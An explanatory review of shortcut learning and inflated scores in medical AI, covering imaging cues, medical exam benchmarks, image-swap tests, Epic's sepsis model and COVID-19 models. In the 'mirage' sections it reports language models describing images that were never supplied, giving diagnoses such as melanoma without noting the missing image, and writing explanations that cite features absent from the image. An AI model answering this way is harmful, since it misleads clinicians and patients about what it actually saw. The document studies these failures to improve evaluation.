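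Small medical studies could easily have a correlation of that size by accident, for example if one hospital recruits more patients and another more volunteers. The two devices were different versions of the same model, so identical machines might be harder to tell apart. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* that patient sex can also act as a shortcut in these images. In the 2026 data, the device influenced the images more than sex did.

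Protserov and colleagues found equipment cues in videos of keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder. Their models mark where it is safe or dangerous to cut. Experienced surgeons keep their instruments and the light on the safe zone, so a model can learn to mark the area around an instrument as safe. If a less experienced surgeon then moved an instrument to a dangerous place, the model might mark that place as safe too.

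The researchers had no correct labels for frames close together in time, so they compared the model's predictions for pairs of frames with nearly the same background but the instrument in a different position. Pasting pictures of instruments at random positions in the training images made the predictions more consistent, by 4 percentage points on average and 9 in the worst cases. Adding random bright spots reduced the share of "dangerous" pixels that could switch to "safe" under different lighting from 5% to 1.5%. A model can be consistently wrong, but the usual segmentation scores did not get worse.

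The training and test images came from 136 institutions in 37 countries. This variety could not remove the shortcut, because surgeons everywhere point their instruments at where they intend to cut.

### Auditing for unknown cues

Most of these studies began with a suspected cue. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit of more than 20 detection methods, many of which it applies directly to a network's image embeddings. On CheXpert, a large chest X-ray collection, six to eight of 13 methods detected patient sex in the embeddings of each of seven networks.

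But three of the methods also detected a shortcut in artificial data that contained none. Excluding those three, only three to five of ten methods detected sex on CheXpert, and two or three did on a second collection, MIMIC-CXR. Three or four detected age and race on CheXpert, and two did on MIMIC-CXR. As with partial-input baselines, a detection shows only that a cue is available, not that a diagnostic model relies on it.

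*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that audits comparing groups of patients miss differences in image acquisition that are not in the clinical records. Cleaning the data beforehand may help. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that checks large X-ray collections and suggests which images a person should review.

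Training can also discourage a network from using image regions outside the lungs. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty when a network's attribution map has more weight outside the lungs than inside. This penalty and a second one, for relying too much on brightness, texture or shape, together raised one network's F1 from 0.899 to 0.931.

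This is weak evidence that the network stopped using shortcuts, because the training and test images came from the same multi-source COVID-19 collection. The researchers also appear to have added flipped and rotated copies of the rarer images before splitting the data, so versions of the same X-ray could be in both sets. And a penalty for relying on areas outside the lungs can't stop the network from using differences in sharpness or contrast, which also affect the lungs.

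### When hospital information is legitimate

Doctors also use information from outside the image. They know that a hip fracture is more likely in an older patient who has just fallen, and that patients on a ward are usually sicker than outpatients. Whether a model should use such information depends on when it becomes available, whether it will stay reliable, and what the doctor thinks the model's score means.

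Doctors insert a chest drain only after somebody has made the diagnosis, so a model meant to find new cases should not rely on it. The scanner is a borderline case. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to one machine, knowing which machine was used does help predict illness, but the association can disappear as soon as the hospital buys a new scanner or changes its routine. A left/right marker that differs between two datasets is no help in diagnosing patients outside those datasets.

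Age and a recent fall are real risk factors for fracture, and Badgeley and colleagues argue that a model working alone can benefit from using them. But a doctor who already knows about them may count them twice when using the model's advice. In their study, 3% of the hip X-rays showed a fracture. Suppose a recent fall multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to 11%. If the model's score already reflects the fall and the doctor adjusts for it again, the estimate rises to 33%.

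To simulate this, they combined the image model's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent, and got an AUC of 0.84. A single model given both reached 0.86. The difference is small, but AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, so it would not show whether risk estimates were three times too high for everyone who had fallen. Supplying age, symptoms and hospital variables as separate, visible inputs would let a doctor see how much of the score comes from the X-ray.

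## What do high scores on medical question-answering benchmarks show?

The best general-purpose language models now answer nearly every question on medical exams correctly. Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on US licensing questions, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, a summary of a study in *Nature Medicine*. Two specialised tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, scored 89.6% and 88.4%. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored above 95% on Japan's national exam.

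Scores this high make it hard to compare models. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* adds that as scores approach the maximum, a benchmark also becomes less informative about how well a model would handle other medical problems. The US questions are also public, so models may have seen some of them in training.

### Altered and invented exams

Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in medical exam questions with "none of the other answers", making that the right answer. A model that knows the medicine can still find it by ruling out the other options, but the models they tested did worse on the altered questions. That could mean the models had relied on recognising familiar answers. But the altered questions are also harder, because a candidate has to be sure that every other option is wrong instead of choosing the best one. Exam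 writers rarely make "none of the other answers" correct, so an experienced human candidate might avoid it too.

Griot and colleagues (2024) tested language models on an exam about an organ that doesn't exist. The models couldn't have known the answers but scored well above chance, so the wording must have given some of them away. However, a language model wrote the questions and may have added cues, as Chandak and colleagues suspect happened in MMLU-Pro. Exams written by people may therefore give away fewer answers.

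García-Hidalgo (2026) looked for such cues in Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The exams took place after the tested models had come out, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the models' scores. GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models answered 839 questions in 12 set-ups, which differed in the model, the reasoning effort and the prompt. The best set-up got 94.8% right.

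A classifier that used only surface features of the questions scored 34.4%, and always choosing the longest option scored 34.6%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so length is a real cue, but it can explain very little of a score near 95%. A model that guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer would need to know 93.1% of the answers to score 94.8%. If it chose the longest option instead, it would need to know 92.0%. García-Hidalgo also found no clear link between the surface features and whether the models were right.

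The classifier could use only the features it was given, and a fine-tuned language model might find subtler ones. Still, this evidence suggests that the models passed the Spanish exams mostly through knowledge of the answers.

A model's score isn't equivalent to a doctor's, even if the model knows the answers. García-Hidalgo compared how hard each question was for people and for the models. A simulation predicted that the two measures of difficulty would have a correlation of 0.63 if the models were simply better versions of the human candidates. The actual correlation was 0.40, so somewhat different questions were difficult for the models. A high exam score suggests that a human candidate also has related abilities that the exam didn't test, because people who have the tested abilities usually have the others too. These abilities may not be related in the same way in a language model.

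The models did worse on questions with images. Their odds of answering correctly were about a third of their odds on other questions when they received the image, and about a ninth when they did not. A model that gets 95% of the other questions right would therefore get roughly 86% of the image questions right with the image and 68% without it.

Other studies also found that models struggled with images. On the Japanese exam, one of the main types of error was confusing left and right on X-rays and CT scans. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ten models got 88.4% of written tasks about low back pain right but did poorly at diagnosis from images alone. The two results aren't directly comparable because the image test was exploratory and deliberately difficult.

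### Journal quizzes without the pictures

In 2025, researchers at Microsoft tested leading models on 1,141 image questions from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) and 743 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), with and without the images.

| Model | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 80.9% | 67.6% |
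| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 74.9% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 37.3% |

GPT-5 lost less than 4 points on JAMA when the images were removed. It may not have relied on a shortcut, because the questions describe the patient's case, and a doctor can often work out a diagnosis from the history and symptoms before looking at a scan. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text. The JAMA score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can reason from a written case to a diagnosis, but poor evidence that it can read medical images.

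The researchers also picked out 175 NEJM questions that seemed to require the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing among the five options would give 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored almost the same as GPT-5 without the image. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without it because it usually refused to answer, as a careful doctor would.

To find out where the blind answers came from, the researchers replaced the wrong options and kept the question and the right option:

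| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5, without image | GPT-5, with image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

When all four wrong options were replaced, GPT-5's blind score fell to chance, so its earlier success must have depended on the original ones. The right answer may have stood out among them, or the set of options may have matched a published quiz in GPT-5's training data, allowing it to reproduce the answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

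The last column is good evidence that GPT-5 uses the image. With new wrong options, the image raised its score by 71 points. The new options probably matched the images less well than the old ones did, which made them easier to rule out, but only for a model that used the image.

In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with the word "unknown". The blind scores of the four models that usually answered rose by 4.7 points on average, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models eliminate options by their pattern. But ignoring "unknown" and guessing among the other four options raises the chance of success from 20% to 25%, which accounts for the whole increase.

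The researchers also replaced some images with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. A model that answered from the text or from memory would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, but these models chose the answer supported by the new image about half the time. Some of the remaining errors could be due to memorised answers or to text that still fitted the old diagnosis, but others may be misreadings of the new image.

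### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues, who proposed the B-Clean filter, measure blind performance with a mirage score, which is a model's accuracy on a benchmark without the images divided by its accuracy with them. GPT-5's mirage score on the 743 NEJM questions would be 67.6 / 80.9, or 84%.

On average, two Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on three medical and three general benchmarks when tested without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top of that range.

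The mirage score overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. The study's questions from VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, all have yes/no answers. If a model scores 75% with the images and 50% by guessing at random without them, its mirage score is 67%, even though it learned nothing from the text.

On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so its mirage score is 71%. Guessing gives 22%, and subtracting that from both scores gives a fairer figure. This leaves 39.5 points with the images and 21.8 without them, so GPT-5.1 kept 55% of its above-chance accuracy without the images. That is still a lot for a benchmark meant to test whether a model can interpret microscope images.

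Scores on a blind test also depend on how the prompt is worded. GPT-5.1 usually did better when it was given only the question than when it was also told that the image was missing and asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues conclude that blind tests in which models are asked to guess, a common way to screen questions, can underestimate how much the text reveals about the answers. They suggest that a model can draw on more of the benchmark's hidden patterns when it answers as if it had the image. Alternatively, the warning might just make the model more cautious.

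Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 subject areas and sent them to models with no images attached. More than 60% of the time on average, every model described details of the images without pointing out that they were missing. When the researchers added instructions of the kind common in benchmark testing, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

They then asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from scans, heart tracings and skin photographs that they had not provided, 200 times for each of five types of image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases were more common overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming diagnosis with no sign that the image was missing.

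A model's written reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. Asadi and colleagues found that models' descriptions of missing images looked the same as their descriptions of real ones. In the Microsoft tests, manual checks found correct answers with explanations that described features that weren't in the image.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images, on the text of the benchmark's public training questions. On the held-out test questions, it outperformed every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

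Qwen2.5 came out a year before ReXVQA, so its original training data probably didn't include the benchmark's questions. It must have learned patterns that link the questions to their answers, as the fine-tuned models did in Brown and colleagues' Test-set Stress-Test.

This comparison is unfair to the radiologists and the larger models. The small model could train on up to 572,952 questions from the same source, while the radiologists had no such chance to learn the patterns in the benchmark's questions. The small model's score still means that beating radiologists on ReXVQA isn't enough to show that a model can read an X-ray, though it doesn't prove that the other models ignored the X-rays or used the same patterns.

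The leading models in these tests date from 2025. Their newer versions might rely more on images or decline to answer more often when an image is missing. On the Polish image benchmark described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 got far fewer questions right without the images than GPT-5.4 did. Some of the tests are public, so researchers can repeat them on new models. MCML (2026), a machine learning centre in Munich, describes one such set of tests, in which researchers use changing questions instead of a fixed benchmark to find weaknesses in medical models.

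Better models won't fix ReXVQA, however, because the patterns are in its questions. A more capable model should learn them from the training set at least as well as a weaker one.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

A blind test measures how well a model answers without the image, so it can't show whether the model uses the image when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* by keeping the question the same and changing the X-ray.

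They tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes/no questions, most of which asked whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia. Five of the systems received the X-ray and the question. Two received only the question, and one, RAD-DINO, used only the X-ray. For each question about a finding, the researchers made two swaps:

- **Same-label swap.** They replaced the X-ray with one from another patient for whom the right answer was the same. A model that reads X-rays well should keep its answer.
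- **Opposite-label swap.** They replaced it with one from a patient for whom the right answer was the opposite. A model that reads X-rays well should change its answer.

They then looked at the questions each system had originally answered correctly:

| System | Input | Accuracy | Answers changed, same label | Answers changed, opposite label | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAD-DINO | X-ray | 72.2% | 17.7% | 59.5% | uses image |
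| Gemma-4-26B | both | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% | uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | both | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% | uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | both | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% | uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | both | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% | unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | both | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | ignores image |
| MedGemma-27B-text | question | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | ignores image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | question | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | ignores image |

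(RAD-DINO's accuracy covers only the 1,852 questions about findings.)

A system's category depends on how much more often it changed its answer when a new X-ray changed the right answer than when it didn't. Gemma changed its answer much more often when the right answer changed, so it was responding to the finding. Mistral changed its answer about equally often in both cases, so it reacted to the new X-ray without following the finding. LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to every question. All eight systems kept their categories on a second X-ray collection, CheXpert, although this was guaranteed for the two that received no X-rays.

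Lotfinia and colleagues emphasise that when the X-ray was replaced with one that had the opposite label, the four systems that use the image still gave the same answer to about half of the questions they had first answered correctly. A model can keep its answer because it misreads the new X-ray, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the systems ignored the image half the time. The clearest example is RAD-DINO, which kept 40% of its correct answers even though it doesn't receive the question's text and so can't be answering from it.

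Averaging the share of answers a system kept after same-label swaps and the share it changed after opposite-label swaps gives an estimate of how well it read the replacement X-rays. This estimate is about 66% for Gemma and 61% for Qwen3-VL. On the original X-rays, the four systems that used the images had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on patients with and without the finding) of 62% to 69%. The swap results are therefore about what one would expect from models that use the X-rays but don't read them very well.

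The overall accuracies are harder to interpret. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no X-rays, beat two of the systems that did. On one block of 452 questions, it scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma. Every X-ray in that block showed the finding asked about, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%, and the text-only model answered "yes" to most questions. On 1,976 questions selected because the answer depends on the X-ray, its balanced accuracy was 53.0%, close to chance, compared with 63.4% for Gemma.

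A system that defaults to one answer can also be right without a usable image or any clue in the text. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with visual noise or a photograph of a cat, the three systems that used both the image and the question said "no" whenever they answered. They were therefore still right about many patients who didn't have the finding. Gemma usually declined to answer when shown the cat, replying "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

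Some systems also responded to the relevant part of the X-ray. When the researchers covered the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, Gemma changed 29.8% of its correct answers. It changed 3.0% when they covered a patch of the same size in a corner, and 9.6% when the patch was in a comparable part of the chest. How much the systems used the image varied by finding. After an opposite-label swap, the image-using systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%.

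In a reader study, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the eight models scored between 50.0% and 73.0%, the opposite of the ReXVQA result. Because the set had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, a model gained nothing from always giving the same answer, and the radiologists' advantage became visible. The two comparisons used different models and questions, so the balancing may not explain all of the difference. Larger commercial models might also do better.

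### Two ways to answer without looking

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes two reasons why a model may give the same answer with and without an image. Sometimes the model answers directly from the text, and sometimes the same model forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers as if it had seen one.

They looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They labelled a response to a question with an image as a "mirage" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as not a mirage if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They then paired mirage and non-mirage responses to differently worded versions of the same question about the same image, and trained simple classifiers to tell them apart.

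Classifiers that compared the two responses in a pair were right 97% of the time for Ovis and 96% for Qwen3-VL on VQA-RAD, but only 71% and 76% on MedXpertQA, which gives more information in the text. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that imagined images are more common on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain little information, and that answers inferred from the text are more common on benchmarks with more detailed questions. If so, removing textual clues from a benchmark would address only the second cause.

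The evidence for this is indirect. A model that uses a normal X-ray to correctly answer "no" would still get the "mirage" label if its default answer is also "no", so the label doesn't establish that the model didn't use the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and leave causal tests to later work.

### Training a model to ask for the image

A model that declines to answer when the image is missing would be safer in a clinic, and its score without images would no longer make its visual skill look better than it is. As described earlier, Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the image was blank or didn't match the question. Further experiments showed that training on blank and mismatched images was essential, since teaching a model to refuse in general did not have the same effect.

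They also offer an explanation for the alarming diagnoses. Ordinary training never includes a question with a missing image, so the model doesn't learn how to respond to one. It may then answer as if it had the most likely image for the question. Medical images often enter training data because they show something unusual, so the most likely image may show a disease.

After the training, the models no longer answered questions about blank images as if they could see something. Most of the remaining errors were on wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, and these errors are also the hardest to judge. Two people who checked samples of the models' responses disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to such images and 13 of 140 to blank ones. A question such as "Is there a fracture?" makes sense for either patient's X-ray, so the question and image don't always contain enough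 information for the model or the person checking it to identify the wrong X-ray.

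## How have inflated scores misled decisions about clinical use?

In the best-documented case, hundreds of US hospitals adopted an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outside researchers had tested it adequately. In most other cases, researchers found that a model's score was unreliable but did not show that any hospital had acted on it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the software that many US hospitals use for patient records. Its original sepsis model, released in 2018, gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, updates it several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

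Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, which is within Epic's recommended range:

- the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total
- 843 of the flagged stays (12%) involved sepsis
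- it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%)

Flagged patients therefore had only a 12% chance of having sepsis, compared with 7% for all patients. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients the alerts caught. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of the 183 who had not been treated in time.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more than 67% of cases. It would not change the AUC, which covers all thresholds.

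Some of the gap between Epic's figures and the Michigan result comes from different definitions. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

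### Doctors' orders as a shortcut

Suppose a patient develops a fever at 10:00. At 10:30 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics. The orders enter the patient's record and raise the risk score, which triggers an alert at 11:00. At noon the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An ordinary validation counts this alert as an hour early, although the doctor acted half an hour before it.

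Orders are a strong cue because doctors place them for patients who already look ill. They can also be part of the label. Under the widely used Sepsis-3 criteria, for instance, researchers usually identify a suspected infection by a culture and antibiotics close together in the record. Epic's original model used antibiotics as an input.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model depended on what doctors had already done. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and kept only the scores from before a chosen point in each stay:

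| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and any order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as among all patients, so the alert carried no information. The timing matters for most patients because in 85% of sepsis cases, an order came before the patient met the criteria. Counting only scores from before the blood culture order lowered the AUC the most, to 0.53, compared with 0.61 when the cutoff was the order for fluids.

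The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 partly because less is known about a patient earlier in the stay. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If the earlier timing lowered both models' AUCs equally, it accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15 drop for Epic's model, and the orders account for the remaining 0.06.

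Jenna Wiens, who led the study of Epic's AI sepsis model, suspected that the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Epic responded that several organisations had published positive results from using the model in practice.

### From a score to adoption

Hospitals adopted the model partly for reasons other than its score. Epic says it doesn't charge for the model, and it paid hospitals that adopted its technology. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises an investigation by the news site STAT that found payments of up to $1 million under an "honor roll" programme. Epic said the programme was voluntary and required a sepsis model, but not necessarily Epic's.

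Employees of several health systems told STAT that the tool routinely failed to spot sepsis in advance and often raised false alarms. Five years later, STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reported that doctors had ignored the alerts or hospitals had turned them off.

Harm to patients is much less certain. Epic cited a 22% fall in sepsis deaths at Prisma Health and a 7% fall at Yale after they introduced its model. These falls don't show that the alerts were accurate, because a hospital that introduces the model may also change how its staff look for and treat sepsis. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model. None of this evidence shows how many patients the alerts harmed or saved.

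### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that the new version relies less on antibiotic orders and uses a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The fourth column uses the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

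| Health system | AUC before sepsis | AUC before the first order | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 20.0% |

The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the new version seems to depend much less on doctors' orders. It also beat the original at every site, where the original's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

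The last column shows an important gap. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed nearly a third of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and the model could give no reliable early warning for those patients.

Alerts from the new version were also live during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders can help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

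Even a sepsis alert that comes before the official onset may be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases, and on average they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Emory, the median correct alert came 1.9 hours before that point. Sepsis may be easier to recognise in a written summary than on a busy ward, so the 7-hour figure probably overestimates how early doctors could act in practice.

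In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new version.

### The COVID-19 models

In 2020 researchers produced a large number of models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course, many with nearly perfect scores. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed models of every kind, and *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed those based on chest X-rays and CT scans.

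| Review | Search ended | Search results | Assessed in detail | Judged fit for clinical use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wynants and colleagues | 7 April 2020 | 4,909 titles | 66 models | 0 |
| Roberts and colleagues | 3 October 2020 | 2,212 papers | 61 papers | 0 |

(The Wynants figures come from the review's first update. Its authors kept adding models, and *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records* cites a later version with 145.)

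The second zero applies only to the 61 papers that passed a quality check, not to all 2,212 in the search. Most of the 2,212 were irrelevant or duplicates. Of the 319 that remained after a full reading, Roberts and colleagues dropped 258 in the quality check, mostly because the papers left out basic information such as how the researchers had chosen the final model. Some of the models in those papers may have worked, but readers had no way to tell.

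Many of the surviving papers had designs that made shortcut learning likely. Several compared adults with COVID-19 to children without it, so a model could score well by telling adults from children. Of the 61 papers, 47 tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an external test, but one of those tests used a collection that included the training images.

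An external test can also contain a shortcut. Wynants and colleagues list a CT model that scored 0.996 on a measure equivalent to the AUC in an external validation where the COVID-19 cases came from China and the controls came from the United States. A model that only distinguished the two countries' scanners would have scored just as well.

The reviewers also found problems unrelated to shortcuts, such as small samples and vague reporting, and they didn't test the models for particular cues. Direct evidence of shortcuts comes from experiments such as DeGrave and colleagues' work on the markers in X-rays. Both reviews assessed publications, not how hospitals used the models, so they are warnings about inflated scores, not evidence that those scores changed anyone's care.

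### What an inflated score costs

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients for a disease that 2% of them have, so 200 are ill and 9,800 are not. In the developer's test, the model caught 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and cleared 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). On the ward, where a cue from the test data no longer works, its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 80%.

| | Promised: 90% and 90% | Actual: 70% and 80% |
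| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill patients caught | 180 | 140 |
| Ill patients missed | 20 | 60 |
| False alarms | 980 | 1,960 |
| All alarms | 1,160 | 2,100 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 15.5% | 6.7% |

The hospital misses three times as many ill patients as it expected and gets twice as many false alarms. If it planned staffing for 1,160 alarms, it has 940 more to answer.

Healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 49 to 1, so most alarms would be false even if the model performed as promised. A low share of true alarms is therefore not in itself a sign of a shortcut, but it can surprise a hospital that has only seen results from a balanced test set. If half the patients in the test were ill, 90% of alarms would be correct if the model performed as promised, compared with 78% at its actual performance.

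The table also counts every caught case as useful. In the 2021 Michigan study, only 183 (22%) of the 843 patients whom Epic's model correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics. At that rate, about 30 of the 140 caught patients would not have received timely antibiotics, and staff would answer about 70 alarms for each of those 30.

### What regulators and hospitals ask for

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial AI systems in the field reached clinics through the 510(k) or De Novo routes of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or through similar routes abroad. Under 510(k), a maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. De Novo is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Neither route always requires a trial showing that patients do better.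 The FDA also lets makers agree on a plan for future updates in advance, and in draft guidance from January 2025 it asks them to describe their test data and report results for different groups of patients.

US law exempts certain decision-support tools from FDA review if clinicians can independently review the basis for the advice. Epic's original sepsis model reached hospitals without FDA clearance, and Singh called for more regulatory oversight after the 2021 study.

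The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. The Act requires makers of such systems to use suitably representative data, check it for biases, provide for human oversight and monitor the product after sale. Checking for biases could reveal a shortcut, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act set August 2027 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year.

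TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 standard for reporting studies of prediction models, lists what researchers should disclose, such as where the patients came from and how the study defined the outcome. A reader with those details could notice that the cases and controls came from different countries. But the standard doesn't require researchers to test for shortcuts, so a study can follow it fully and still report an inflated score.

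Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally, and recommend that each hospital do this validation. Some health systems are becoming more cautious. *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* (Diaz, 2026) describes one in Savannah, Georgia, that plans to introduce Epic's AI features gradually and with clinical oversight.

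### Which checks would catch a shortcut

External validation works best at exposing shortcuts when the cue differs between hospitals. *Toward universal representations of the living* (Vallée, 2026) describes a warning system that learns one hospital's practices, such as how often staff monitor patients and order tests, and fails at a hospital with different practices. Vallée cites reviews in which AUCs typically fell by 0.05 to 0.15 for radiology models and 0.04 to 0.10 for intensive-care models when researchers tested them elsewhere. A different mix of patients or different labelling can also cause these drops, so they do not directly measure reliance on shortcuts.

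Testing a model at a second hospital won't expose a shortcut that works the same way at both, such as detecting chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Suppose that at each hospital, doctors order a blood culture for 80% of patients who turn out to have sepsis and 10% of those who don't. A model that only detects the order has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUC of 0.85 at both hospitals. It performs equally well in external validation, but it never flags a patient before a doctor has suspected an infection.

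The table compares how the usual checks deal with these two kinds of cue:

| Check | Cue that differs between hospitals, such as the scanner | Cue that hospitals share, such as doctors' orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test on a random split | misses it | misses it |
| External validation | often catches it | misses it |
| Local validation before use | catches it if the cue fails locally | misses it unless researchers check the timing |
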